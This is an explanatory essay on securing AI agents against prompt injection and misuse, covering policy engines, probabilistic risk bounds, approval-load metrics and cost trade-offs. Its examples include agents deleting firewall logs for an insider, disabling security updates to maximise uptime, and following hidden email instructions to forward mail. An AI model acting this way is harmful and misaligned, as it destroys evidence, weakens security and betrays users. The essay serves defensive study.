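One argument against relying on fixed rules is that they can allow harmful actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and four other agencies, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to most files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that investigators might need.

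A better rule would have prevented this, either by limiting the agent to the files that patches change or by checking whether the insider was allowed to request the deletion. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. This is harder to prevent, because administrators sometimes have good reasons to postpone an update, and code would have to judge the reason.

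Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, give an example with no attacker. A user asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike. If both Mikes work for the company and may read the update, neither a list of recipients nor a label will stop the email.

Rules strict enough to catch more of these cases would also block useful work. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted or may be theft, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by researchers from several companies and universities who think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The designs in that paper gain security by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

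Companies also accept some risk from people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the employee, but the company can tolerate this because its software limits how much any customer can receive. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of copies of one model can all fall for the same lie, whereas employees differ. But it also shows how much the two sides agree on, because the refund limit is itself a fixed rule outside the agent.

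### Using both

Google's approach combines the two kinds of protection. In the design that Díaz and colleagues describe, a policy engine checks each action before it happens. It might block any purchase over $500, ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500, and leave smaller ones to the agent. Training and classifiers then make bad small purchases less likely. (The engine would also need a limit on the total, or a hijacked agent could make fifty purchases of $99.)

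*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends fixed controls wherever a rule can be expressed outside the model, and best-effort controls for the remaining risk. This division is sensible, though it can be hard to tell which kind of control is protecting the data.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design for Google's browser in which an agent may read some websites and may click or type only on certain others that are relevant to its task. Code enforces these limits, but a model helps decide which sites are relevant, so an adversary that replaced this model could approve any site. Google reduces this risk by keeping web content away from the model. The simpler first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

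Another model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so the page's text does not reach it directly, although the planner that proposed the action has read the page.

The main organisations now agree that the model alone isn't enough, but they differ on what users should do about it:

- **OpenAI** doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated tests found a new class of attacks, and wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. When ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, a feature called Safe Url is meant to detect this and either ask the user or block the transfer. OpenAI offers the stricter Lockdown Mode but says most users don't need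 it. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode, but took its existence to mean that the default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.
- **Google** still favours layers, and its developer advice puts the boundaries outside the model. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, discuss agents that issue refunds and change databases. They want the model to do the reasoning while "the underlying infrastructure enforces strict limits", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.
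- **The NCSC** is the most cautious. In his December 2025 post, David C wrote that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also endorsed a simple rule, which is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. The joint guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive.

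Alex's assistant would fail the NCSC's test, because it reads unreleased sales figures. David C's rule would be less strict. The assistant could read a stranger's email, but after that it could do only what the stranger could do.

### A proven bound on an uncertain rule

A company may want to forbid sending sensitive files to outsiders but have only a classifier's estimate of which files are sensitive. The usual solution is to pick a threshold and treat the estimate as a yes or no. Risks below the threshold can then add up unnoticed. If two files have a 45% and a 25% chance of being sensitive, both fall below a 50% threshold and can be sent, but the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 70%.

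In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that an action breaks a rule. In their example, an agent runs file A through a redaction tool, combines the result with file B and sends it to a vendor. A is sensitive with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The vendor receives sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

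If the three events are independent, the risk is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But they may not be independent. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so both happen with probability 0.1, and this never coincides with B being sensitive. The risk is then

0.1 + 0.2 = 30%

A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one, but would have allowed it if it had assumed independence. Finding the exact worst case takes too long for complicated runs, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve an easier problem whose answer is never lower than the true worst case. Their approximation may therefore block some actions that the exact calculation would allow, but never the reverse.

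The bound requires correct probabilities. An engineer can measure how often the redaction tool fails on test files and use the upper end of the confidence interval. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change this failure rate, either because the tool receives only trusted input or because it resists manipulation. They don't test this assumption, and adaptive attacks on classifiers succeed by raising the failure rate. If an attacker could word file A so that the redaction always failed, the worst-case risk would rise from 30% to 100%. So although the bound is proven, the protection is best-effort unless the error rates hold under attack.

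The researchers tested the method on records of agent runs, using randomly generated probabilities and leaving out the most complicated runs. It blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the chosen threshold, while a method that assumed independence missed up to 40% of them. The strictest threshold tested still allowed actions with a worst-case risk of up to 20%. The method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not how often real data would leak.

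The bound can become useless on long runs. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%. The program then has to block the action or ask the user.

### Counting approvals

Asking the user for approval is also a burden, and comparisons between restricted and unrestricted agents often leave it out. FIDES completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an ordinary agent without checks, but FIDES had to work without human help, while the ordinary agent could take any action. Few companies would deploy an agent with no restrictions. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code can read on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls.

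Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures that take approvals into account. Let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that need approval, and let n be the number of tasks. Then

approval load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR@k (task completion rate at k) is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, completes three that need 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@4 is 75%. The earlier comparison was between FIDES's TCR@0 and the ordinary agent's completion rate with unlimited approvals.

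The approval load has to be read together with the completion rate, because an agent can reduce its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. It tells the planner the rules and the label on its context. Before viewing hidden text, the planner must explain why it needs to, and it can ask the user to endorse that text. Prudentia doesn't change the code that enforces the rules, so a poor plan leads to more approvals or a failed task but doesn't get past a check.

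These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

When the ordinary agent could ask for approval as often as it needed, label checks did not lower the share of tasks it completed. Code could confirm that some actions were safe, so the agent had to ask less often and was, by that measure, more independent under these hard rules.

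Prudentia had a slightly lower approval load than FIDES with o3-mini and a much lower one with the newer o4-mini, 19.2 against 36.8. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks with o4-mini, 73.2% against 75.7%, but this explains very little of the difference, because it still needed about 46% fewer approvals per completed task.

For some tasks, the rules don't make the agent less useful. On WASP, a test of agents that use websites, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the planner to read what strangers wrote.

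### One endorsement or ten approvals

Endorsement makes the most difference when one piece of text leads to many actions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list in an email labeled "untrusted". Each of the list's ten items requires a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can complete all ten actions with that one approval.

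However, the single decision carries more risk. Suppose the sender has hidden an eleventh item in the email, an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. A user who endorses the email without noticing that item also authorises the forwarding. With separate approvals, the user would get a request to forward the mail, which is much easier to recognise as wrong.

Kolluri and colleagues don't offer a similar shortcut for releasing private data. Whether a release is appropriate depends on who will receive the data and why, so Prudentia asks about each action.

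### Approval fatigue

Ten separate approvals protect the user only if he reads all ten requests. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they approve them without thinking. They cite earlier research on the problem but give no figures for agents, and their experiments assume that a person would catch every harmful request. No attacks succeeded against any of their AgentDojo agents, but this result depends partly on that assumption.

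The other evidence is indirect. Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow", which ends the prompts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC warns that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions. The rarity of malicious requests also suggests that users will lose interest. If an agent asks for 50 approvals a day and one a year is malicious, the user sees about 18,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

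Careful reading doesn't always help either. Alice couldn't tell that the meeting date she approved encoded a revenue figure. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts show the data's labels and where it came from. Alice might have hesitated if the prompt had shown that the date depended on a revenue report Bob wasn't allowed to read.

Human approval is therefore a best-effort protection, even when code reliably triggers the requests for it. Hard rules can make it more effective by reducing the number of requests, so people are more likely to read the ones that remain.

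### When a 1% failure rate is tolerable

Whether a company needs a hard guarantee depends on what a failure would cost. If attackers make n attempts a year, a share p of them succeed, and each success costs L on average, then

expected yearly loss = n × p × L

A hard rule that would stop these attacks is worth adding if it costs less than this, including the work it blocks and the time people spend on approvals. The figures below are invented, and both agents fail on 1% of attempts:

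| | Refund agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected successes | 10 | 1 |
| Loss per success | $50 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Stricter rule | An employee approves all 20,000 refunds | Payments go only to saved accounts |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The company should tolerate the 1% failure rate for refunds but not for payments. The payment rule would be worth its cost if a successful attack cost more than $100,000 on average.

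The expected loss is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, as long as p is the correct average, but the actual loss can be much larger. If the payment agent's attempts are independent, the company has a 37% chance of losing nothing in a year and a 26% chance of losing at least $4 million. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. The same applies to harms that money can't repair, such as the publication of medical records.

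Attackers can also change n and p. If they found a way to fool the refund agent 90% of the time, the expected loss would rise to $45,000, which is still less than the cost of checking every refund. They would probably try more often too, so the company should also limit total refunds.

These losses stay small only because code limits each refund to $50. If the agent could refund $10,000 at a time, ten successes would cost $100,000, and the same 1% failure rate would no longer be tolerable.
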